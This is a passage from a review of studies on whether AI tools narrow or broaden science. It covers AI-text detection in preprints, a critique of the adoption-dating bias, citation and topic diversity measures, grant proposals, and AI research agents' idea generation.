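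AI papers had lower disruption scores than conventional papers, despite their higher citation counts. Hao and colleagues infer that AI mostly helps scientists develop existing fields, not start new ones. They similarly worry that if careers depend on using AI, fewer scientists may take on questions for which data are scarce, such as how natural phenomena began. The study provides no direct evidence of such a shift, because it doesn't track any topic that scientists abandoned.

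They also accept that a narrow focus can be useful, since several teams working on the same problem can check one another's results and reach practical solutions sooner. But they worry that scientists may settle for the best answer within a familiar area and miss a better one elsewhere, like climbers who all take the same route up a popular mountain and never look for a higher one. *The Thrill of Surprise* adds that this outcome isn't inevitable, and proposes using AI predictions to identify findings that would be surprising.

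## What scientists who write with language models produce and cite

Hao and colleagues' classifier misses scientists who draft or polish a paper with a chatbot and don't mention it in the abstract. To find them, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues searched for traces of language models in the wording of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), they reported that scientists who start using language models post many more papers and cite newer, slightly less cited work. If the result on citations holds, it counts against the worry that AI tools steer everyone towards the same famous papers.

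The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The team left AI research out of the main analysis because the field was growing so quickly that its growth alone could have produced a rise in output.

### Detecting AI-assisted abstracts

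The detector compares how often words appear in human and machine writing. For each archive, the team took abstracts from January to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model rewrite them. This gave two probabilities for any sentence *x*: *P*(*x*), the probability of its wording in human text, and *Q*(*x*), the probability of its wording in rewritten text. The detector then estimates α, the fraction of an abstract's sentences that a language model has modified, by finding the value between 0 and 1 that maximises the sum over all its sentences of

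log((1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*))

A preprint counts as AI-assisted if it was posted after December 2022 and its α is above 0.1. One sentence that clearly reads like machine writing can be enough to put an eight-sentence abstract over this threshold. The team chose 0.1 because abstracts above this value became more common after 2022, while those below it became rarer.

The scores correlated fairly well with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector (0.64), but only weakly with those of another academic detector (0.15 to 0.30). The detector also can't identify people who use a language model only to find papers or write code. That group may be large, since *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that reading and writing together make up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

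### Output before and after the first flagged abstract

Kusumegi and colleagues followed 168,553 authors who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, and counted each author's preprints per month from January 2022 to June 2024. They classed an author as an adopter from the month of their first flagged abstract onward. All co-authors of a flagged preprint counted as adopters. The comparison group was authors with no flagged abstract by June 2024, and the team gave each of them a random "adoption" month.

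The team then ran an event study around these months using a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. The regression controls for lasting differences between authors and for changes over time that affect everyone. The overall estimate excludes the adoption month because every adopter, by definition, posts at least one preprint that month.

| Estimated gain in monthly preprints | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
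|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| White names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| Fewer earlier preprints | 44.4% | 57.0% | 63.1% |
| More earlier preprints | 33.9% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

The article reports a 43.0 percent gain on arXiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, but the supplement gives 37.7 percent for that group and 43.0 percent for all authors with East Asian names. In a simpler model, the gain on arXiv is 0.83 preprints a year, where the authors had averaged 2.38 in 2022. Output rose in 138 of 148 arXiv fields, including all 86 with at least 200 authors.

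The team used names and institutions to estimate who was a native English speaker. They concluded that language models help most when writing in English takes a lot of effort, and that scientists outside English-speaking countries will probably produce a growing share of papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether polished writing still indicates good research. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The researchers worry that editors may rely more on an author's reputation or institution if writing no longer helps them judge a paper. That could concentrate attention on established scientists,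 but they didn't test this possibility.

### How the dating rule can create a rise

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that dating adoption by the first flagged abstract makes output appear to rise even if language models have no effect. The more papers an author posts in a month, the more likely it is that at least one will be flagged. In Hao and colleagues' study, this affects who counts as an adopter; here, it also affects the date of adoption.

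Suppose an author posts papers as a Poisson process with a constant average of μ a month, and the detector flags each paper independently with probability *p*. Flagged and unflagged papers then form two independent Poisson processes, with averages of *p*μ and (1 − *p*)μ a month.

In the month before adoption, the author can't have posted a flagged paper, because that would have made them an adopter already. All of that month's papers are therefore unflagged, and their average number is (1 − *p*)μ. No such restriction applies after adoption, so the average is μ again. The event study uses the month before adoption as its baseline and reports the logarithm of the ratio:

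log(μ / ((1 − *p*)μ)) = −log(1 − *p*)

The author's usual output, μ, cancels out. If the detector flags 30 percent of papers, the coefficient is −log(0.7) = 0.36. Output then appears to rise by 43 percent (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), although the author is no more productive than before.

For example, take an author who averages 0.2 preprints a month, about the arXiv average in the study. With *p* = 0.3, the expected number of preprints is 0.14 in the month before adoption, 1.17 in the month of adoption and 0.2 in each later month. Leaving out the adoption month removes the spike but not the low baseline. Renault and colleagues ran the original code with the adoption month included and found a sharp jump in output that month.

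The comparison group doesn't correct the bias, because it includes only authors who were never flagged. Under the same assumptions, these authors average (1 − *p*)μ in every month after the detector could first flag a paper, while the adopters return to their normal output. A perfect detector would not reduce the bias either, because the dating rule causes it.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors with constant average output and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The standard statistical test showed a false rise in output in 99.8 percent of cases when they used an author's first flagged paper as the adoption date, compared with 4.9 percent when they chose the date at random.

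They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public data and replaced the detector's flags with ones that couldn't reflect the use of language models. One version flagged papers at random, and another flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word ("data", "paper" or "find"). They also applied the original detector to the period from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, treating December 2020 as ChatGPT's release date.

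| What set the adoption date | Average coefficient | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model detector (replication) | 0.36 | 43% |
| An ordinary word in the abstract | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| Language-model detector before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

The value for random flags is an average over three settings. The coefficient was 0.16 with 10 percent of papers flagged, 0.31 with 20 percent and 0.44 with 30 percent. These are higher than the 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 that the formula predicts, probably because real authors post papers in bursts, which makes months without a flagged paper even less productive than the Poisson model assumes.

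### What remains of the output result

Renault and colleagues don't claim that language models leave output unchanged, and they don't estimate how much of the reported gain is real. The bias depends on the share of papers the detector flags. On arXiv, their random flags produced a coefficient of 0.31 when 20 percent of papers were flagged and 0.44 when 30 percent were, so a share between these values would produce the replication's 0.36 without any real effect. They didn't repeat the analysis for bioRxiv or SSRN, where the reported gains are larger, so the bias would have to be larger to explain them.

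The original study's robustness checks don't settle the question, because they keep the same dating rule. When Kusumegi and colleagues raised the threshold for α from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimate for arXiv fell from 0.362 to 0.201. They argued that a strict threshold hides part of the gain by putting users of language models in the comparison group. Renault and colleagues attribute the fall to the detector flagging fewer papers, which reduces the bias.

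A further check seems to favour the original explanation, but the bias would also produce its result. When the team kept the strict threshold but dropped authors with doubtful abstracts (those with α between 0.1 and 0.5), the estimate rose to 0.375. The remaining authors had no abstract above 0.1 before they became adopters, so their output in those months is as low as in the original analysis.

The dating rule may also partly explain the differences between groups. By the formula, a group with 20 percent of its papers flagged would show a 25 percent rise, and one with 45 percent flagged would show an 82 percent rise, even if neither gained anything. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-generated sentences in papers rose by 6.6 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, but by 2.0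 points less for first authors in English-speaking countries. Scientists in Asia may therefore show larger gains because they use language models more often, rather than because each use helps them more.

According to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay, the comment has since appeared in *PNAS*. Kusumegi and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their article that the adoption date might depend on an author's productivity, and that some types of scientist might be more likely to adopt language models.

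*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) measures language-model use in US federal research grants, rather than relying on an author's first flagged paper, and then counts the papers that follow. Later publications can't change the use measured in a grant, so this design avoids the bias. The study found no detectable relationship between use and output for grants from the National Science Foundation. For grants from the National Institutes of Health, greater use goes with more papers, but the increase is smaller than the one Kusumegi's team reported and comes mostly from papers that are not highly cited. The grants started in 2023 and 2024, so the data cover only the first year or two of publications.

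Researchers can also use the release of ChatGPT as the starting date for everyone. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Kwon and Yang, who found that output rose after the release in a sample of more than 218,000 computer science papers. The release date doesn't depend on how much anyone publishes, but this design doesn't show who used ChatGPT, and other changes at the time could have raised output.

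Surveys don't rely on detecting AI-written text. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, surveyed over 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, that they spent most of this time on more research, and that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. But people can misjudge how much time they save, and extra research time doesn't necessarily lead to more papers.

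### Reading through AI search

Kusumegi and colleagues used arXiv's web logs to study reading. Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. The team compared people who reached arXiv from Bing with people who reached it from Google, before and after that date. Their data included 246 million visits to papers in the first 25 weeks of 2023, but they compared only users who visited both before and after the release.

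Compared with Google users, Bing users opened books and book chapters at a 26.3 percent higher rate after the release. The median age of the works they opened fell by 0.18 years, or about two months, and they shifted towards less-cited works. This is the study's strongest causal evidence, because Microsoft set the release date and the comparison doesn't rely on a detector to identify who was using a language model.

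The logs record which search engine a visitor came from, but not whether they had used the chatbot or the ordinary search results. If many had used only ordinary search, the chatbot's effect could be larger than the estimate. However, the chatbot may have answered questions about well-known papers directly, so fewer people clicked through to them. Obscure papers would then make up a larger share of the remaining visits, even if nobody had started to read more widely.

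### References in adopters' papers

The team also collected 101.6 million references from the preprints and repeated the event study to see how authors' references changed after adoption. "Citations to the works they cite" in the table is based on the average logarithm of each reference's citation count.

| Change after adoption | All three archives | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
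| Books and chapters cited | +11.9% | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Median age of references | −0.38 years | −0.44 years | −0.22 years | −0.42 years |
| Citations to the works they cite | −2.3% | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (not significant) |

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that language models lead scientists to a broader range of work and don't reinforce the existing canon. This is evidence against one way AI could narrow science. If language models mainly recommended famous papers, adopters should have cited more of them, but they didn't.

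The event study uses the same adoption dates as the output analysis. Renault and colleagues discuss only output, and their argument doesn't apply directly to the average age or citation count of an author's references. If flags were random, an author would cite equally old works before and after adoption, however many papers they posted. The argument applies more to the result for books, which counts the books an author cites in a quarter, because authors who post more papers usually cite more books. The team controlled for the number of other references, which should remove much of this effect but perhaps not all.

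A separate analysis in the supplement, which doesn't rely on adoption dates, compares AI-assisted papers with other papers posted in the same period, and in some versions only with papers by the same first or last author. In the same-author versions, AI-assisted papers cited 1 to 7 percent more books, but none of the differences was significant at the 5 percent level. The difference in citations to the referenced works also shrank to about 1 percent or less in most cases. AI-assisted papers still cited newer work, by 0.25 to 0.62 years, and this difference was significant in five of six comparisons.

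The most reliable result is therefore that AI-assisted papers cite newer work. This isn't clearly a sign of breadth, since Evans treated a similar shift as narrowing. It could also explain why adopters' references had fewer citations, because the team counted citations up to July 2024 and newer papers had had less time to collect them.

The study also doesn't measure collective narrowing, because the team didn't count how many different works adopters cited as a group. Suppose ten adopters each used to cite a different well-known paper and now all cite the same new, little-known one. Their references are newer and less cited, but the group cites one work instead of ten.

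Invented references suggest that language models favour well-known scientists when nobody corrects their output. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines references to papers that don't exist. Many credit invented authors, but the real researchers they name have 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than those credited in real references from the same month and field. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the *Science* study counted only references that the team could confirm as real, so this bias would not appear in its results. The two findings are compatible if authors check most of what a chatbot suggests and keep the real, relevant papers.

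*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) measures breadth more directly and finds that AI-assisted papers had longer reference lists, covering a wider range of topics, than other papers from the same period. Longer lists tend to cover more topics anyway, and the paper warns that some of the extra references may be only weakly related to the argument. It measures the breadth of each paper's references, not the range of work that a whole field cites.

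## Topic range since 2022, in published papers and in AI-generated ideas

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers now have about three years of later papers to check for changes in topic range. Published papers show no general narrowing so far. However, grant proposals that show signs of AI writing tend to resemble recently funded projects, and research ideas that AI systems generate without human help are more similar to one another than human papers are.

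### Full texts from 2015 to 2025

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar papers were to one another in each year from 2015 to 2025, using the full texts of about 2.5 million papers. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

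They turned each paper into a list of terms and recorded each term's share of all the terms in the paper. They did this once with all words and once with only scientific terms, which they found by searching the text for the names of Wikipedia pages and page sections.

They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between pairs of papers. For two papers *P* and *Q*, this starts from an average list, *M*. A term that makes up 2 percent of *P* and doesn't appear in *Q* makes up 1 percent of *M*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the two papers depart from this average:

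JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*t*) log₂(*P*(*t*)/*M*(*t*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*t*) log₂(*Q*(*t*)/*M*(*t*))

Each sum runs over the terms *t* in that paper. The distance is the square root of the divergence. It is 0 if the papers have identical lists and 1 if they have no terms in common.

A discipline with 100,000 papers has about 5 billion pairs of papers, so for scientific terms the team averaged the distances within 100,000 random pairs a year. The table shows the yearly change in this average, in thousandths.

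| Discipline | Up to 2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Diversity hardly changed in mathematics and physics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. "Language model" rose from the 970th most common term in computer science papers in 2015 to the 28th in 2025, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th.

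The biomedical figures in the table exclude 105 terms from standard passages on licences, conflicts of interest and authors' contributions. Journals increasingly require these passages, and many of the terms that papers shared came from them. With those terms included, diversity in the health and life sciences fell much faster after 2022, as one would expect if language models were making research more uniform. Most of that decline disappeared when the team removed them.

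Some of it remained, and Bekkerman and colleagues think it comes from standard passages they missed. They haven't shown this, and their tests for the health sciences are inconclusive. One test favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about 7 to 1, but this evidence disappeared when they left out 2025. When they assumed that the change began in 2023 instead of 2022, the faster decline was statistically significant. They attribute this difference to the time biomedical papers take to appear. That delay could explain why a change shows up late, but not what caused it.

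The measure also makes changes look small, because two random papers have little in common and the average distance between them is about 0.98. Two papers would be this far apart if 4 percent of their content used the same terms in the same proportions and the rest had nothing in common (√0.96 = 0.98). The average for computer science fell by 0.016 over the decade. A drop from 0.98 to 0.964 would mean that the common content had grown from 4 to 7 percent. Bekkerman and colleagues call the changes in trend since 2022 imperceptible because they are tiny compared with 0.98, but these changes are larger relative to the small overlap between papers.

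The team compared each discipline with its own past and didn't identify which authors used AI. If AI users had crowded into a few topics while other scientists moved into the topics they left, the average might not have changed. The tests for biomedicine also depend heavily on 2025 because there are only three years of data after 2022.

### Scientists who move between fields

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed individual scientists instead of pairs of papers. They used OpenAlex, which assigns each paper to one of 26 fields, to reconstruct the publication histories of 775,323 authors with papers in PubMed Central.

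The average author published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, 15.6 percent more than the 2011 to 2022 trend predicted. The share of authors who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 percent. Authors' references became less similar to those in their own recent papers, after becoming more similar over the previous decade. The changes were strongest among established scientists and among authors in poorer countries where English isn't a main language, mostly because of authors in China.

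The team's selection criteria may have contributed to the rise. Each author needed at least three PubMed Central papers from 2023 to 2025 but only three publications of any kind before 2022. This favours people who were unusually productive after 2022, and people who publish more tend to appear in more fields. The rise persisted when the team controlled for the number of papers, so this can't be the whole explanation. It also persisted when they assigned fields by journal, so it is unlikely to be just the result of new wording in abstracts changing OpenAlex's labels.

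Science can narrow collectively even when individual researchers range more widely, so the team also calculated a Gini coefficient for the distribution of papers over more than 3,000 OpenAlex topics. The coefficient fell in the major fields after 2022, so papers were spread more evenly across topics. Authors who left their main field also spread out more evenly over other fields. This is some of the most direct evidence against collective narrowing since 2022, but it is mostly limited to biomedicine and can't show that language models caused the change.

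It doesn't necessarily contradict the decline that Bekkerman and colleagues found in the health sciences, because papers with different topic labels can still become more alike in vocabulary as researchers adopt the same methods.

Using a detector like the one Kusumegi and colleagues used, Zheng and colleagues compared authors whose recent papers contained many signs of machine writing with authors whose papers contained few, matched by field, career stage, country group and recent output. The first group already worked in more fields before 2023, and the gap grew afterwards. The researchers describe this as selection plus reinforcement, meaning that exploratory scientists were more likely to take up the tools and then explored even more.

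The share of papers with co-authors from more than one field also rose, from 70.1 percent in 2022 to 76.0 percent in 2025. But among authors whose papers showed many signs of machine writing, the range of an author's own work depended less on the range of their collaborators' fields. These authors may be using AI for help they would once have sought from a colleague in another field. In a separate set of 137,120 papers that list each author's tasks, co-authors' tasks overlapped less after 2022.

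### References and disruption

Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, examined about two million PubMed Central papers from 2021 to 2024. They compared each author's work in a field with the same author's work in that field in other years, to test whether a higher machine-writing score went with a wider range of references or with more disruption. This study and the one by Zheng and colleagues aren't fully independent, because Ni co-authored both and both use PubMed Central.

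They used a simplified disruption score:

*CD* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ)

*N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the original paper but none of its references, and *N*ⱼ is the number that cite the original paper and at least one of its references. If ten later papers cite the original paper and three of them also cite its references, the score is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

A higher machine-writing score was associated with less disruption in 2021, almost no difference in 2022, and more disruption in 2023 and 2024. Yan and Ni link this reversal to the spread of language models. But the estimates were already rising between 2021 and 2022, before most scientists could have used ChatGPT. Among first authors alone, the estimate rose from −0.40 in 2021 to −0.12 in 2022, then to between 0.32 and 0.41 in 2023 and 2024.

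The effect is also small for realistic changes in the share of machine-like text. Going from no machine-like text to entirely machine-like text was associated with a rise of 0.15 in the disruption score, which runs from −1 to 1. An increase of 10 percentage points was therefore associated with a rise of only 0.015.

Disruption scores could rise in this way because of what authors cite, even if their ideas were no more disruptive. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers cite newer work. Later authors are less likely to cite a recent, little-known paper than a famous one, so fewer of them will cite both an AI-assisted paper and its references. This raises the paper's disruption score.

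Yan and Ni measured the range of references by how evenly they were spread over the 26 fields. A higher machine-writing score was associated with a wider range of references in every year, but the estimated effect fell from 1.28 in 2021 to 0.46 in 2024. They take this decline as a sign that papers are becoming more disruptive without drawing on more fields, but note that it doesn't show that AI-assisted papers have become narrower.

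The link may have weakened even if AI has not changed which papers researchers cite. In 2021, the score mostly reflected a formal writing style that happened to resemble machine text. Suppose this style is still associated with a wide range of references, but language model use is not. If language models triple the variance of the scores, the estimate falls to a third, from about 1.25 to 0.42. That is close to the 2024 figure, although nobody's choice of references has changed. This can't explain the change in the disruption results, because it can only move an estimate towards zero, not past it.

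### Grant proposals

Grant proposals show what scientists plan to do, often years before they publish results. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, the study of US federal grants, a Northwestern University team also tested whether proposals with more machine-like text were more similar to recently funded research. They analysed about 5,700 confidential proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from two large universities, including rejected ones, and about 131,000 public descriptions of funded projects.

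For each abstract, they calculated the average distance between its embedding and those of all the projects the same agency had funded in the previous year. They then ranked each year's abstracts by this distance, from 0 to 100. Among proposals by the same investigator, those at the 75th percentile for machine-like text were closer to what the agency had already funded than those at the 25th percentile. They ranked about 5 points lower among NSF awards and about 4 points lower among NIH awards. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern.

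Language models might make proposals sound alike without changing their content. To test this, the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such models were widely used. The rewritten abstracts were almost exactly as far from recently funded work as the originals, so polishing alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But investigators may use language models more for proposals that are already conventional, and comparing proposals by the same person can't rule this out, so the team describes its results as correlations. The Times Higher Education headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), states a causal claim.

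The ranks average about 50 every year, even if every proposal has moved closer to earlier work, so they can't show whether the range as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues' comparison of AI papers with other papers can't show this either.

Agencies may still strengthen this pattern through the proposals they choose. The same increase in machine-like text was associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no clear difference at the NSF. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, asks whether funded research will become less adventurous if AI learns from proposals that succeeded.

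According to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, a study of 12 funders in seven research systems found that applications rose by 57 percent between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. If the number of grants had stayed the same, a success rate of 20 percent would have fallen to 13 percent. The researchers list convergence between proposals as one of the main problems for funders.

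### Ideas from AI research agents

These studies all examine texts that people wrote or approved. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) instead examines ideas that AI research agents produced without any human choosing between them. These agents are programs that use a language model to propose and refine research projects in several steps.

Tang and Yang grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into research areas, and selected 155 areas from 12 fields. The areas included pancreatic cancer, offshore wind power and heavy-ion physics. From these areas, they drew 11,520 sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025, and gave the agents the titles and abstracts.

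They tested five frameworks for generating ideas with five language models. The simplest prompted the model once for an idea. In the others, the model criticised and revised its own ideas, planned a project in stages, acted out a discussion between researchers, or judged competing ideas in a tournament. These four could also search for other papers that had appeared by the time of the starting papers. The instructions in all five called for novelty, and one called for something "unlike anything seen before". The tests produced 219,655 usable ideas.

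| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between pairs in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score, based on similar human papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers were the starting papers for the breadth measure, and later papers that cited at least one starting paper for the other measures.

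The AI-generated ideas were 7.5 percent narrower than the human papers. This held for every framework and model, and for every field except mathematics, where the difference was close to zero. Tang and Yang also measured the distance from the centre of each research area, and the ideas were again closer together.

Using a variety of tools wouldn't have removed the gap. The average distance was 0.572 between ideas from different frameworks and 0.570 between ideas from different models, both still below the human figure.

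### How far to trust the comparison

Machine-written text has a recognisable style, which could make the ideas look more alike than they are. Tang and Yang therefore used one of the models, Gemma, to summarise the research question and method of every idea and every human paper, and measured distances between the summaries. This probably removed most of the difference in style, but the instructions to the agents could also have made the content more uniform. In Agent Laboratory, the framework that acted out a discussion, the instructions required agents to name the machine-learning models they would use, whatever the field. An idea about insurance claims and one about parasites would then have similar methods. This would explain why Agent Laboratory's ideas were the least varied of any framework's but also the furthest from their starting papers.

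The starting papers create a further bias, because an idea that combines five papers tends to fall somewhere between them. Suppose one set of papers lies at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a line and another at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. If the agent's idea for each set falls in the middle, the two ideas are 4 apart, while two papers drawn at random, one from each set, are 4.64 apart on average. The ideas are 14 percent closer together than the papers, even though the agent has no preference for any topic. Human researchers also combine earlier work, so a fairer test of breadth would compare the ideas with human papers that build on the same starting papers.

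Tang and Yang used such follow-up papers for their second measure, but that comparison favours the humans. A paper counts as a follow-up if it cites just one of the five starting papers, perhaps only for a statistical method, whereas the agents had to base their ideas on all five. Some human papers would therefore be far from the starting papers only because they are about something else. Searching for more literature did move the agents' ideas further from the starting papers. The framework without search scored 0.265, and the others scored between 0.313 and 0.382.

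The keyword result measures how well the ideas match popular topics, not how varied they are. Tang and Yang define next year's frontier as the most common 10 percent of keywords in a field. An agent would score badly whether it proposed neglected topics or repeated old ones. The result shows that the agents predict poorly what scientists will soon work on, but not that their ideas are narrow.

The citation scores are the weakest evidence. Nobody has cited the ideas, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on human papers, its correlation with a paper's own score was only about 0.16. The overall score of 0.387 is also lower than the scores for all five frameworks, which range from 0.411 to 0.427. An ordinary average can't be lower than every number in it, so the team must have combined the data in some other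 way. Based on the separate scores, the gap is closer to 15 percent than to the reported 21 percent.

Tang and Yang also asked which parts of each idea were new. A language model judged that 90.4 percent of the ideas used a method that did not appear in the five starting papers, but only 10.5 percent asked a new research question. This fits the impression that AI mostly finds new ways to study familiar problems, but Tang and Yang give no equivalent figures for human papers, many of which also apply new methods to old questions.

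The judgements may also be unreliable. Three models labelled the ideas independently, and for 74 percent of them all three agreed on whether the question was new. If each model had randomly labelled 10.5 percent of the ideas as new, all three would still have agreed on 72 percent. Tang and Yang report a high value (0.77) on a measure of agreement meant for rare labels, but that measure assumes much less agreement by chance.

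Most of the ideas came from four fairly small models, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced only about 1 percent of the ideas because of its cost. It was the only model whose ideas matched human papers on the citation measure, but its ideas also fell furthest below human papers in breadth, scoring 0.518 against 0.585. These results don't suggest that a stronger model would produce more varied ideas, though one model with 2,400 runs is limited evidence.

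The experiment also leaves out the scientists, who in practice usually choose the topic, ask for several ideas, reject the obvious ones and change the rest. They also have a reason to avoid what their colleagues are already doing, because they want to publish first. These choices could add much of the variety that the agents lack, or remove variety if scientists prefer the ideas that look safest.

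### Why papers can stay varied when generated ideas don't

Few published papers so far are likely to have come from an agent's idea, and a small share of narrow ideas would hardly change the average distance between papers. Suppose 10 percent of the papers in an area came from ideas as similar to one another as Tang and Yang's, and the distance between a machine's idea and a human paper was halfway between the average among machine ideas and the average among human papers. The average distance in that area would fall from 0.599 to 0.5945, a drop of less than 1 percent.

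The two kinds of study also compare papers at different scales. Tang and Yang measured breadth within 155 research areas, while Bekkerman and colleagues drew pairs from whole disciplines, where two random papers are almost always about different subjects. In a discipline with 100 areas of equal size, only 1 pair in 100 would come from the same area. If the average distance between papers in the same area fell from 0.90 to 0.80, while papers from different areas stayed 0.98 apart, the overall average would fall by only 0.001. In the life sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues couldn't rule out a fall four times that size.

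A conventional idea can also be new to the scientist who uses it. If a cardiologist asks a chatbot how to use sensors in her research, it may suggest the standard engineering approach. Her work then covers another field, as happened with many authors whom Zheng and colleagues followed, but it adds nothing unusual to engineering.

If language models have made funded projects more conventional, the change may also appear later in published papers than in proposals. The Northwestern team studied grants that started between 2023 and 2025, and many papers from these grants won't have appeared by the end of 2025, when Bekkerman and colleagues' data stop.

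## Causes: rival explanations and natural experiments

AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, and scientists who use AI publish more, but neither result shows why. At least five processes could produce these patterns, and each would lead scientists to respond differently when a new tool or dataset suddenly becomes available. Researchers have studied several such changes, including cheaper laboratory mice, cheaper satellite images, a motion sensor from a games console and the release of predicted protein structures.

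### Five explanations and what they predict

Tools may lead scientists to study topics where data already exist. Hao and colleagues propose this to explain why AI papers cluster, and it fits the moderate correlations they found between the use of AI in a topic and the use of data-related words. If they are right, scientists should move towards whatever a new tool or dataset makes easier to study. Research should then widen when new data cover a neglected subject and narrow when a tool works only on already popular subjects.

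Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, take this idea further and warn of scientific monocultures, in which some methods, questions and viewpoints come to dominate the alternatives. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists favour questions that AI can help answer, and may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. In a "monoculture of knowers", scientists treat AI as if it had no point of view, or every point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers. Messeri and Crockett expect such science to be less innovative and more vulnerable to errors. For example, a flaw in a method that everyone uses would affect everyone's results.

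Their article makes an argument and reports no measurements. If the argument is right, scientists would be bad at noticing their own field narrowing, so a survey in which they deny it would be weak evidence against it. The argument also assumes that AI work replaces other work instead of adding to it.

Another possible explanation is that search engines and links direct readers' attention to papers that are already well known, as Evans argued in 2008. This would change what scientists cite, but would affect what they study only indirectly. The best evidence so far suggests that these tools instead spread attention more widely. JSTOR's archive led economists to cite a greater number of different articles, and Bing users moved towards less-cited papers after Microsoft added a chatbot.

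Ambitious scientists may also adopt tools first. If so, they would have published more than their colleagues anyway, and a tool that reached everyone at once would change little. The gap between users and others should then shrink when researchers compare scientists with similar records, as it did in Hao and colleagues' matched comparison. Dating adoption by an author's first flagged abstract can also make output appear to rise when it has not.

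Fields could also narrow simply because they grow. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. (James Evans also wrote the 2008 study of online journals.) They found that fields that publish more papers replace their central ideas more slowly. In large fields, the same papers stay at the top of the citation rankings, and new papers rarely join them.

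Their explanation is that attention is limited. A researcher can follow much of a field that publishes 500 papers a year, but not one that publishes 50,000. Readers and reviewers in the larger field fall back on work they already know, so authors struggle to get published, read and cited unless they connect their papers to that work. Each connection adds a citation to the established papers. A new idea competes with thousands of others, and too few people notice it at the same time for it to spread.

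Kim and colleagues found little change in citation concentration after correcting for growth. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the preceding claim, because they counted only citations that articles received within two years of publication, and a field's classics are mostly older than that.

If growth causes the narrowing, concentration should rise with the number of papers in a field, whether or not its scientists use new tools. Chu and Evans can't fully separate growth from the passage of time. They acknowledge in the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a small new field may try many approaches until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, which may then help it grow. In that case, the canon would become fixed before the field grew.

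AI could still narrow science by making fields larger. If it helps scientists write more papers, new ideas may get less attention, including those of people who never use AI.

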